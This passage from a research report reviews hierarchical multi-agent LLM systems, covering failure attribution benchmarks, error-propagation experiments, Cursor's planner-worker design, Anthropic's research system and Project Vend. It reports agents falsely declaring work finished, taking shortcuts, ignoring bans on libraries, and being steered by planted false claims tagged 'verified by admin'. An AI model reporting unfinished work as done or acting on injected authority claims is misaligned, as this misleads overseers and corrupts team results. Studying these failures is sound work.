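The rise from 25.0% to 40.6% is only five more successes out of 32 small programs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +38 percentage points. Cemri and colleagues conclude that simple repairs aren't enough and that these systems need deeper redesign. ChatDev still failed on most of the small programs, which supports their first claim. But the mathematics results don't support the need for redesign, because the improved prompt did at least as well as the new structure with both models.

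### Later models and other kinds of team

The models in that study are now old. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to runs by three newer models and included successful runs. Wrong checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of failed and 14% of successful runs with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since an agent can wrongly approve work only if the work contains a mistake. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also had this fault, so finding it in a transcript doesn't establish why the run failed.

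In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another, agents criticised one another's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a minority view.

The categories of failure also depend on the type of system. Cemri and colleagues studied teams whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep their own private context and may serve different people. Its delegation failures include the lead never integrating the work it handed out and never discovering what a helper can do. The second is missing from Cemri and colleagues' list. The paper also claims that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated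 steps don't arise when each agent has its own context. Those three modes account for about 21% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. The claim seems too strong for repeated steps, since an agent working alone can also repeat itself.

### Finding the agent and the step

*Failure attribution* is the task of identifying which agent caused a run to fail and at which step, so that a developer knows which agent to fix. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines that step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. A mistake isn't decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. In the supplier example, the specialist dropped the condition, but the decisive failure is the manager's if the manager is supposed to compare the specialist's report with the interns' lists. If the manager has no such duty, the decisive failure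 in the same transcript is the specialist's.

People also find this hard. Agreement between the experts' first independent labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows that a failure may have several reasonable explanations, so a judge that picks a step other than the official one isn't always wrong.

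The first benchmark for failure attribution, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed runs and records only what the agents wrote. By Chen and colleagues' account, models given the whole log at once named the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases and the right step in about 13%. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three systems, this time with everything each agent had read. They gave the judge the correct answer to each task and varied what else it could use:

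| What the judge has | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Complete record, and the ability to re-run steps | 67% | 33% |

The extra detail helps because a log of outputs shows the order of events but not what information each agent had. Without the brief given to the cost specialist, nobody could tell whether it ignored an instruction to report conditions or never received one. Re-running a step with a different input is the only method here that tests a cause directly, but it added only about seven correct steps in 220.

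Managers' mistakes are probably among the hardest to locate. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of the failures, often by dividing the task badly or choosing the wrong agent, and the damage might not appear until much later. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that came early in a run and 52% of those that came late.

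*DeFA* (2026) reports that judges reading the original Who&When logs one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. The second figure is less useful than it sounds because runs in part of that benchmark average only about ten steps, and a margin of three on either side can cover seven of them.

#### Errors planted on purpose

*Who&When Pro* avoids arguments about blame by replaying successful runs up to a chosen step and injecting an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes.

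Planted errors can be easy to recognise for the wrong reasons. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs in which an agent played a text game and an error had been planted. A simple program that scored the words of each step separately, without comparing steps, found the planted error every time. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. The process that planted the errors had also left the agent's reasoning blank after the error. Small models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the blanks.

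Natural mistakes give fewer such clues. On a second benchmark, a similar word-scoring program found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much newer model, also found 55% of the natural ones. On a third benchmark, where the task is to name every faulty agent in a conversation, GPT-4.1 identified the exact set in 20.7% of cases. On that benchmark's more lenient measure, it scored 50.0, compared with 49.2 for blaming every agent.

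Failure attribution can be useful even when it is unreliable. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained to trace failures, partly on deliberately planted ones. Feedback from the model improved the results of existing agent teams by 4.8% to 14.2%. Xu and Gao's findings give reason to distrust such a model's benchmark score, but the teams' improvement is harder to dismiss.

A coarser diagnosis may be enough for some purposes. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined only whether a failure on a software task was the agent's fault or due to a defect in the task. The best judge, which could run the code, agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.83 against 0.93). Weaker judges blamed the task too often. A manager with the same bias would keep rewriting a sound brief when it should replace the worker.

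### How one mistake reaches the whole team

A mistake does more damage if other agents build on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent *i* relies on a particular false claim in round *t*. In the next round it is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The spread term β is the chance that reading the claim in one colleague's output leads an agent to adopt it. The correction term δ is the chance that an agent which has adopted the claim drops it in a given round, whether through checking, second thoughts or forgetting. The first part of the formula covers agents that already held the claim and still do, and the second covers new converts.

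While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

βρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the connections feed a message back into circulation. For a manager exchanging messages with *w* workers, ρ is √w, and for *n* agents who all read one another it is n − 1.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues estimated β and δ by planting an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In centralised teams, β was 0.67 and δ was zero. A worker that reads the notice in the manager's messages would have a 67% chance of adopting it after one round, 89% after two and 96% after three. With four workers, βρ is 1.34. Since δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, later correction could not stop the early growth. The team would have to make agents less likely to adopt the claim in the first place. In teams where all agents read one another's messages,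 β was only 0.37, but an agent with five colleagues who hold the claim still has a 90% chance of adopting it in a single round.

The condition is a test for loops, and it can make a pipeline look safer than it is. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so by this formula an error never grows, yet each agent can still pass it to the next. When the researchers tried six common frameworks, the claim moved down the chains step by step. In five of the six, it eventually reached every agent, including in some teams with reviewers.

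The correction rate of zero was probably due more to this particular claim than to how agents behave in general. The notice was plausible, it had the authority of a standing instruction, and the agents may have had no means of checking it. In a separate test, the researchers put false claims into ordinary messages. When stated plainly, a claim corrupted the final result less than 12% of the time in most combinations of framework and task. With a phrase such as "verified by admin" attached, it succeeded in at least 85% of cases in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. Both β and δ therefore depend heavily on how a claim is presented.

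### Managers as filters and as broadcasters

Kim and colleagues found that groups with a manager multiplied errors far less than independent agents did. That seems to conflict with a model in which the centre of the network is the most dangerous place for a mistake. Xie, Zhu and colleagues' own experiments show how both can be true. They planted the same kind of error either in the manager or in one worker, in two frameworks where all messages pass through the manager:

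| Framework | Error starts with the manager | Error starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% of agents adopt it | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

A worker's mistake could reach other workers only through the manager, who usually didn't pass it on. The manager's own mistakes went directly to every worker, with no one in between to catch them.

Whether a central manager limits the damage therefore depends on where mistakes begin. If a fifth of them start with the manager, which is near the low end of what Chen and colleagues found for decisive failures, the average mistake would reach 28% to 33% of the team. In the fitted model, the final share is 98% when all agents read one another. The comparison is rough because it combines different systems and uses an error that was unusually hard to reject. It also ignores the harm when a worker's mistake doesn't spread but still spoils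 that worker's part of the job.

Checking is therefore most useful on what the manager sends out. Xie, Zhu and colleagues built a program that splits each message into separate claims, blocks those that contradict confirmed facts and tracks where the rest came from. Its middle setting saves money by fully checking uncertain claims only when they come from influential agents, such as those that summarise or decide. Across its settings, the program kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. In the supplier example, this would mean checking the manager's two briefs against the officer's request before checking the interns' lists.

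### A simulated company over a year

Most of these runs last minutes or hours, while a company has to keep to a plan for months. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year at a software company with 15 agents in three tiers (a boss, managers and workers). Its system, TaskWeave, breaks a yearly goal into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. It stores each result with a note of who produced it and what it relied on, so that agents can look it up in later tasks. Managers revise their plans after seeing what the workers finished.

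Another model turned every monthly and weekly plan into a checklist and used summaries of the work to judge which items the agents had completed, either on time or eventually.

| Model | Monthly, on time | Monthly, eventually | Weekly, on time | Weekly, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 91% | 71% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 82% | 93% | 87% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 82% | 79% | 93% |
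| Moonshot-v1-8K | 71% | 84% | 73% | 92% |
| GLM-4-Flash | no usable plans | no usable plans | 58% | 68% |

A sixth model, LLaMA3.1-70B, couldn't produce usable plans of either length. The others are all old and mostly small, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can manage. But all four models with usable monthly plans eventually finished a smaller share of their monthly goals than of their weekly ones. DeepSeek-V3 left about five of the 28 items in a typical monthly plan unfinished.

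Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower monthly rate to the longer chains of commitments, obstacles and delayed results in monthly goals. Managers may also have dropped some goals when they turned monthly plans into weekly ones, in which case agents could complete nearly every weekly item and still miss the monthly goal. If dropped goals were the whole explanation, the monthly rate divided by the weekly rate would be the share of goals carried into the weekly plans, between 89% and 96% depending on the model. This is a very rough estimate of Williamson's fraction *a* for one level of planning.

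These scores compare long plans with short ones, not the company's first months with its last, so they can't show whether its coordination decayed over the year. The judge also relied on summaries of the work, and agents' reports can overstate what the agents did.

Agents also divided the work poorly, at least when they ran on weaker models. Zhu and colleagues compared each role's share of tasks with the share experts would expect in such a company. Gemini and DeepSeek used more of the roles and stayed closer to the expected shares, while GLM gave some roles far too many tasks and others almost none, although its managers were free to delegate more widely.

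Larger organisations didn't obviously do worse. A simulated factory with about 50 agents in four tiers completed 88% of its tasks, and a simulated government agency with about 100 agents in five tiers completed 86%. But the two had different tasks, and neither was compared with a smaller or flatter organisation doing the same work.

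## Reports from systems in use

Most of the teams described so far were built only for experiments. Since 2025, several companies have written about hierarchies of agents that they use for their own work or sell to customers. These reports are good evidence that a design can work, and of what broke and what it cost. But most have no comparison group, so they can't show whether a single agent with the same budget would have done as well. The companies also choose which systems to write about, and many sell the models or tools involved.

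### A lead agent with parallel researchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the two-layer hierarchy behind Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's files. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at once. Each searches in its own context window and sends back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and either starts more subagents or finishes. Once it finishes, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

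A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. This is a relative gain, so if the maximum score was 100%, the single agent must have scored below 53%. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The subagents divided up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Few tasks are as easy to divide as this one, where finding one company's board doesn't depend on finding another's.

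This report compares a group of agents with a single agent, but their budgets weren't equal. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a group used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. On BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. That correlation doesn't show that a single agent could have made good use of four times as many tokens, because its context window might have filled up first. Zou's teams, for example, kept part of their lead over a single agent that had the same amount of computing.

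Much of the engineering went into teaching the lead agent to delegate. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The lead agent also gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which led one subagent to look into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic changed the lead agent's prompt so that each set of instructions included an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

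The prompt also gained rules about effort. Finding a simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than ten subagents. Under these rules, the purchasing officer's comparison of three contracts would need two to four subagents, not the nine agents in the three-tier arrangement.

Anthropic doesn't report how much each of these changes helped. It advises developers to start with about 20 test questions, because an early change to a prompt might raise success from 30% to 80%. On 20 questions, that is a rise from 6 correct answers to 16, which is unlikely to be luck. A 5-point improvement would be one more correct answer, so 20 questions are too few for choosing between two prompts that both work fairly well.

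The lead agent had to wait for each batch of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect a subagent that had gone off course. Anthropic also considered most coding tasks a poor fit for such a system at the time, because they had fewer parts that could be done in parallel.

### How Cursor arrived at planners and workers

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried using a hierarchy of agents for coding. Its main project was to build a web browser from scratch, which involves many subsystems that have to fit together. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) gives a first account, and Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs that Cursor tried and abandoned.

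When Cursor used a single agent, it lost track of the work and kept announcing success too early. Cursor then gave a group of equal agents a shared file to record what each was doing. Before changing the file, an agent had to take a *lock*, which kept the others from changing it until the agent released the lock. Agents held locks too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without one. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

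Cursor next let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if somebody else had altered the file in the meantime. This reduced the waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts. Cursor then began to separate roles:

| Design | Who did what | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Each picked its own tasks from a shared file | Waiting, confusion over locks, nobody took on hard problems |
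| Planner, executor, workers and judge | One agent planned everything first, another led the work, and a judge decided whether to run another round | The slowest worker held up each round, and the plan couldn't adapt |
| Continuous executor and workers | One agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged the work, with no separate judge | The executor stopped starting workers, did tasks itself and declared the job finished too early |
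| Root planner, sub-planners and workers | Planners only plan, and workers only carry out tasks | Cursor kept this design |

In the final design, the root planner is responsible for the whole goal but writes no code. When part of the job is large enough, it starts a sub-planner for that part, and the sub-planner can start others. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends a single report to the planner that requested the task. Workers don't communicate with one another. Their reports include concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the task, so a planner can receive information it didn't request.

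Cursor's system is one of the clearest examples of a working system with three or more layers. Its runs mostly peaked at several hundred agents, and a single planner would have had trouble reading all their reports. Lin says sub-planners helped on large projects where one planner would have become overwhelmed. Yuan and colleagues found that extra levels of delegation lowered scores, but they tested at most six agents.

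Cursor tried the designs one after another, and Lin gives no score for any of them, so the sequence isn't an experiment. Cursor's equal agents also failed partly because of the locks. Dochkina's equal agents did well by taking turns, with no shared file to compete for. The avoidance of hard problems is better evidence for assigning responsibility, because it continued after Cursor replaced the locks.

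Cursor also removed a layer, an *integrator* agent that checked and combined the workers' output, because hundreds of them had to queue for it. Lin found that workers could resolve conflicts between their changes themselves.

Cursor also didn't insist that every change be correct before it went into the shared code. When it did insist on this, one typing error could stall the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin reports that once Cursor allowed some errors, the error rate stayed small and steady. For example, if agents submitted 1,000 changes an hour, 5% of them broke something, and another agent repaired each fault after half an hour on average, about 25 faults (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5) would be open at any time, however long the run lasted. The code still needs a final clean-up before release, which Lin recommends. The approach wouldn't suit actions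 that nobody can undo, such as sending an e-mail to Cedar.

### What Cursor's agents built

The agents worked on the browser for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. At their peak they made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Lin says the system needed no intervention once it started, although people revised the instructions between runs.

Outsiders were sceptical at first, because the automatic checks on the published code were failing and there were no instructions for building it. After Cursor addressed these problems, Willison (2026) built the browser and opened Google's home page and his own website, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Both pages were legible and mostly correct, with glitches such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's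 chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works". Goldman describes such systems as buggy, expensive and not yet ready for business use.

Cursor also used long-running agents on its own product. Replacing one of the product's main software frameworks took more than three weeks, with 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed early automatic checks but still needed careful human review. Another project made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor had already merged that code. Lin credits the speedup to "a long-running agent", in the singular, so the hierarchy may have contributed little to the result closest to ordinary use.

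In July 2026 Cursor published something closer to a controlled test. It gave an old and a new version of its system the same models and the same amount of time to rebuild the database program SQLite, then scored each result by the share of hidden tests it passed. With the model Grok 4.5, the new system reached 80% in four hours, while the old one ran into so much trouble that Cursor paused it before its second hour. The new system also did better with every other set of models.

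According to The Decoder, Cursor says that dividing the work helps more by keeping each agent's context small than by saving time. Yuan and colleagues' results suggested the same. But Cursor compared one hierarchy with another, so the test can't show that either is better than a single agent. *Cursor Agent Swarms* adds that the company was testing its own product on one task, and that SQLite has an unusually thorough set of tests. There is no similar set of tests for checking a supplier recommendation.

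In some of Cursor's runs one model did everything, and in others a leading model planned while a fast, cheap one carried out the work. Quality was similar throughout, but costs varied enormously. Similarly, in Rui Liu's experiment on software repair, a strong manager with a cheap worker did about as well as the strong model alone. Cursor has an interest in this result because it makes its own model, and it tried only some of the possible combinations.

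### What prompts fixed and what they did not

Lin concluded in January that the harness and the models matter, "but the prompts matter more". The follow-up contains evidence on both sides.

Several observations suggest that the wording of prompts matters. Agents building a web browser were told simply to implement the web's technical standards, and they spent their time on obscure features that few sites use. They also relied on other people's code libraries, despite instructions to build the browser from scratch, until a later prompt listed the libraries they must not use. Asking a planner for 20 to 100 tasks produced a much more ambitious plan than asking for "many tasks", which produced only a few.

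More prompting didn't teach agents to handle locks, and rewording prompts didn't clear the queue at the integrator. Cursor relieved the overloaded executor by dividing its duties among different agents. Agents paid too little attention to the browser's speed until they had both explicit instructions and enforced time limits. The choice of model also mattered. Lin found that GPT-5.2 kept working where Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. These cases suggest that prompts are good at telling agents what to aim for, while problems with sharing files and waiting for one another need changes to the program or to how the agents are organized. They don't support a general ranking of prompts above harness and model.

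Lin and Anthropic built different systems but give some of the same advice. Both recommend stating quantities as numbers, and both prefer relying on the model's judgement where possible to writing out every step. Lin also advises against explaining things the model already knows, and reports that bans work better than reminders. For example, a rule against partial implementations worked better than a reminder to finish them.

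A drawback of detailed lists is that agents tend to neglect whatever isn't on them. Lin doesn't say how often any of this happened, so the advice is based on experience with one system.

At Anthropic, an agent tried out a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote its description. Anthropic reports that later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. It also warns that small changes to the lead agent's prompt can alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, so a developer has to retest the whole group after changing one part.

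### An AI chief executive over an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have also tried an AI manager in a real but very small business, a shop in Anthropic's offices run by an agent called Claudius. In the first phase of the experiment, Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which an agent called Seymour Cash became chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on financial decisions.

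Under Cash, the shop's chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up revenue entirely, so some of the leniency had apparently shifted from discounts to refunds. Anthropic doesn't give the sums, so outsiders can't work out the net effect, but it suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash.

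Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered in January, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash calculated the gap between $2,649.20 in sales and a $15,000 target as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

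Claudius also lost track of who its manager was. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius believed this and announced that a staff member named Mihir was now the chief executive. The people running the experiment had to reinstate Cash. The episode shows how easily a few messages can overturn a chain of command if no program outside the models keeps a record of it.

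Anthropic found other changes more useful. It prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer, and Claudius's stock system now always showed what each item had cost. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius was more successful than Cash partly because it had a separate job.

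It is unclear which change improved profits, because Anthropic also replaced the model with newer ones and its employees grew tired of pressing for deals. The evidence about Cash is more direct. The requests it approved or refused show that this manager was a weak check, even without a second shop for comparison. More forceful prompts later stopped some of the odd behaviour, including the late-night conversations, so another chief executive might do better.

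### Keeping the manager's context clear

A manager's own context can also cause problems. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a coding session in which a manager agent had four subagents working. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5½ minutes, so running in parallel they finished in 12 minutes instead of nearly 25.

Garg expected the main cost to be duplicated effort, since each subagent had to read much of the same code. But twice, when the manager checked on its subagents, the tool returned the complete record of one subagent's work, which ran to tens of thousands of tokens. The record stayed in the manager's context, and the manager reread it at every later step. If one check added 40,000 tokens and 50 steps followed, the manager would reread 2 million tokens.

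Garg distinguishes this expense from a second problem, which is that the more irrelevant text a context holds, the harder it is for a model to pick out what matters, even if plenty of room is left. Garg sees the main benefit of delegation as keeping failed attempts and long searches in the workers' contexts, so that only the useful results reach the manager. Garg recommends keeping together tasks that need the same understanding of the code, since splitting them makes several agents learn the same things.

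Garg turned the experience into a few standing rules:

- Start two to four agents at a time, and consider merging tasks before starting five or more.
- Don't fetch a full record to answer a simple question about progress.
- Don't let an agent run commands that affect the whole codebase while others are working in it.
- When two tasks need the same files, consider combining them.

In a later session, Garg discovered that subagents don't automatically receive the manager's active skills, which are special instructions. Garg first considered requiring human approval before every delegation, but decided that approval would soon become automatic and wouldn't solve the problem. Instead, the manager now has to name the relevant skills in each order and say where to find them. Garg's general advice is to give the manager the missing fact before adding a procedure.

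Garg acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The claim that status checks used more tokens than duplicated reading came from the manager agent's assessment of its own mistakes, and Garg had no exact token counts. The limits on the number of agents suited one model and one kind of work.

Other developers have found repeated checking expensive too. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes from an industry event, reports second-hand that about 60% of one company's token spending went on checking whether proposed code changes were ready. Two speakers recommended having an ordinary program watch for events and wake the agent only when there is work for it to do.

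Some products give managers more to read. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced that its coding agent, Devin, could divide a large task among other Devins, each with its own virtual computer, monitor their progress and combine the results. Cognition also lets the manager read its workers' full records so that it can learn to divide the next task better. That could help, but it could also fill the manager's context, as happened in Garg's session. A subagent could read the records instead and send back a short account of what went wrong.

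### Companies that use less hierarchy

According to Wroblewski's notes, the software company Sentry uses one agent, Junior, for nearly every kind of work instead of a hierarchy of agents. Junior has one standing prompt and no assigned roles, and it contributes more code changes than anyone else at the company. David Cramer, who built it, advises others to skip role play and treat the agent like an intern who comes back when finished or stuck. Sentry enforces important procedures in code, for instance by rejecting a tool call that skips a required step.

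Junior is an intern with no agent managing it. Its output shows that one capable agent with good access to information can do a lot, though the number of changes it makes doesn't measure their value. Many people at Sentry can give Junior separate tasks, so the company may have less need for an agent that divides up the work.

The developers of Intent, an open-source system for coordinating agents, still recommend organising agents like a company with specialists, but specialists and delegation are now optional, and the model decides when to use them. Clement Pang, one of the developers, said that parallel work is still useful for jobs such as translating an app, which breaks into many small, clear tasks. Pang also values reviewers that haven't seen the earlier discussion, because they regularly notice options that the first agent never considered. Letting the model decide has a risk, since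 most of the models that Ding and colleagues tested were poor at judging when delegation would help.

In 2025 Cognition advised most people not to build multi-agent systems, because agents working in parallel made conflicting choices about style and unusual cases. Yan reports in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition now uses several agents successfully when only one makes changes at a time and the others contribute in ways such as reviewing or advising. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which a small, fast model consults a larger one on selected problems.

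Yan also says that most ideas for large groups of agents writing in parallel have not caught on. This seems at odds with Cursor's hundreds of workers, but the two companies had different goals. Cursor built its browser for research and could tolerate broken code for hours or days. Cognition sells agents that work on customers' software, where two conflicting changes may cause more harm than a slower job would.

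### How large a task agents can take on

Cursor's reports show how much work a group of agents can produce, but not how large a single assignment an agent can handle. OpenAI published figures on this in November 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results for work that OpenAI's researchers handed to agents:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
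|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The researchers also changed what they delegated during those months, so the increase reflects some mixture of better agents and better choices about what to give them. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

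These rates give a rough idea of what a manager agent could gain by splitting a job. Suppose it divides a six-hour task into two three-hour parts, each with a 46% chance of success. If the results are independent, both parts succeed only 21% of the time (0.46²), compared with 35% for an agent that does the whole job. If the manager could recognise every failure and order one fresh attempt, each part would succeed 71% of the time, and both 50% of the time. Splitting therefore helps only if someone reliably notices failures. Real retries would help less, because the second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first.

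People often provide that help. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. By October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, according to The Rundown AI. Such counts can't show how many agents worked under another agent, since OpenAI's earlier count of simultaneous agents included both the agents a person had started and their subagents.

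An agent that can finish half a day's work on its own works at the level of a fairly responsible junior employee. The figures give little evidence of whether it could manage others, and OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' judgement on research questions. Anthropic's measure better reflects seniority. Anthropic estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised.

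### What the systems cost to run

If a chat costs 10 cents, a single agent's work would cost about 40 cents and a multi-agent answer about $1.50, by Anthropic's ratios and at the same price per token. Paying $1.50 is trivial for a decision about a large supply contract but expensive for checking an address. Anthropic also concludes that the task has to be valuable enough to justify the extra tokens.

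Large coding runs use far more tokens. Lin says that Cursor's agents used trillions on a single goal. Lin doesn't give a total, but at an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, every trillion would cost $1 million. The real average could be well below that, because providers often discount text a model has recently read.

At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The increase is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. List prices are what customers would pay, and OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. The survey measures how much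 they value the agents, but not how much more research they produce with them.

A team of five spent thousands of hours building Junior, and Cramer thinks most companies shouldn't try to build their own system. At Sentry, the scarcest resource is now people's attention. Junior puts its questions and finished changes into an inbox, where they wait until somebody has time to read them.

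## Who oversees and answers for delegated work

A company whose agents manage other agents has the same shortage of human attention as Sentry, but on a larger scale, and it must also decide who answers for a mistake that no person saw. Surveys give some idea of how many companies have put agents into their reporting lines, but much less information about whether a particular person answers for each agent.

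### Tracing a figure about organisation charts

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Boston University and the consultancy BCG, surveyed 1,261 private-sector managers in human resources and finance. They were recruited through a commercial network of experts, and about half were directors or vice presidents. Of these managers, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, and 31% said its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. Citing this survey, PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (July 2026) reported that nearly one in four leaders said their companies list agents on organisation charts. PYMNTS took the figure from Forbes, which was reporting on an article in the Harvard Business Review.

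The paper dates the survey to January 2025, which may be a mistake for January 2026. According to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles first came across the practice at a conference in October.

The 23% is a share of managers, although Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reports it as a share of firms. The share of firms may be much lower, because agents appeared on org charts most often at large companies, and several respondents could work for the same one. People in other departments might also have answered differently.

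An agent can have a place on the organization chart without managing anyone. The paper's example of an "AI employee" is a bookkeeping agent that has a job title and monthly performance reviews, but nobody reports to it. It matches invoices to orders and drafts approval memos, and a human manager must sign off before any money goes out.

Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, advice Wiles repeats in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Neither the paper's main results nor the press coverage gives a figure for how many agents already have such a person, so PYMNTS's headline is a warning rather than a survey finding.

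### What a job title does to a reviewer

The study also included an experiment, and its final analysis covered 813 of the managers. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were the same for every group, but the researchers told one group that an AI tool had drafted them, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee called Alex had.

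Across all the managers, the label made no detectable difference. Among those whose organisations already listed agents on charts, the "AI employee" label did worse than the "AI tool" label:

| Measure | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | about 72% |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
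| Responsibility managers gave the AI system | 19% | about 27% |

The fall in accuracy is the 16% that the press reported as missed errors, though F1 also penalises false alarms.

These results are tentative. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to this subgroup, only about 60 of them saw each label, and the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point rise in requests for review would run from roughly 4 to 40 points. Managers also earned a bonus for requesting another review if they had caught less than half of the errors, and paid a penalty if they had caught most of them. Since the "AI employee" group did worse, some of its extra requests may have been good judgement. The companies were not randomly assigned to use charts, so other features of those companies may explain the difference, although the researchers found no similar pattern by company size, industry or use of AI.

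The shift in responsibility is the most relevant result here, because a company can't impose consequences on ALEX-3. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that nobody can hire or fire an AI, so some person has to be responsible for the process.

### Agents that replace managers

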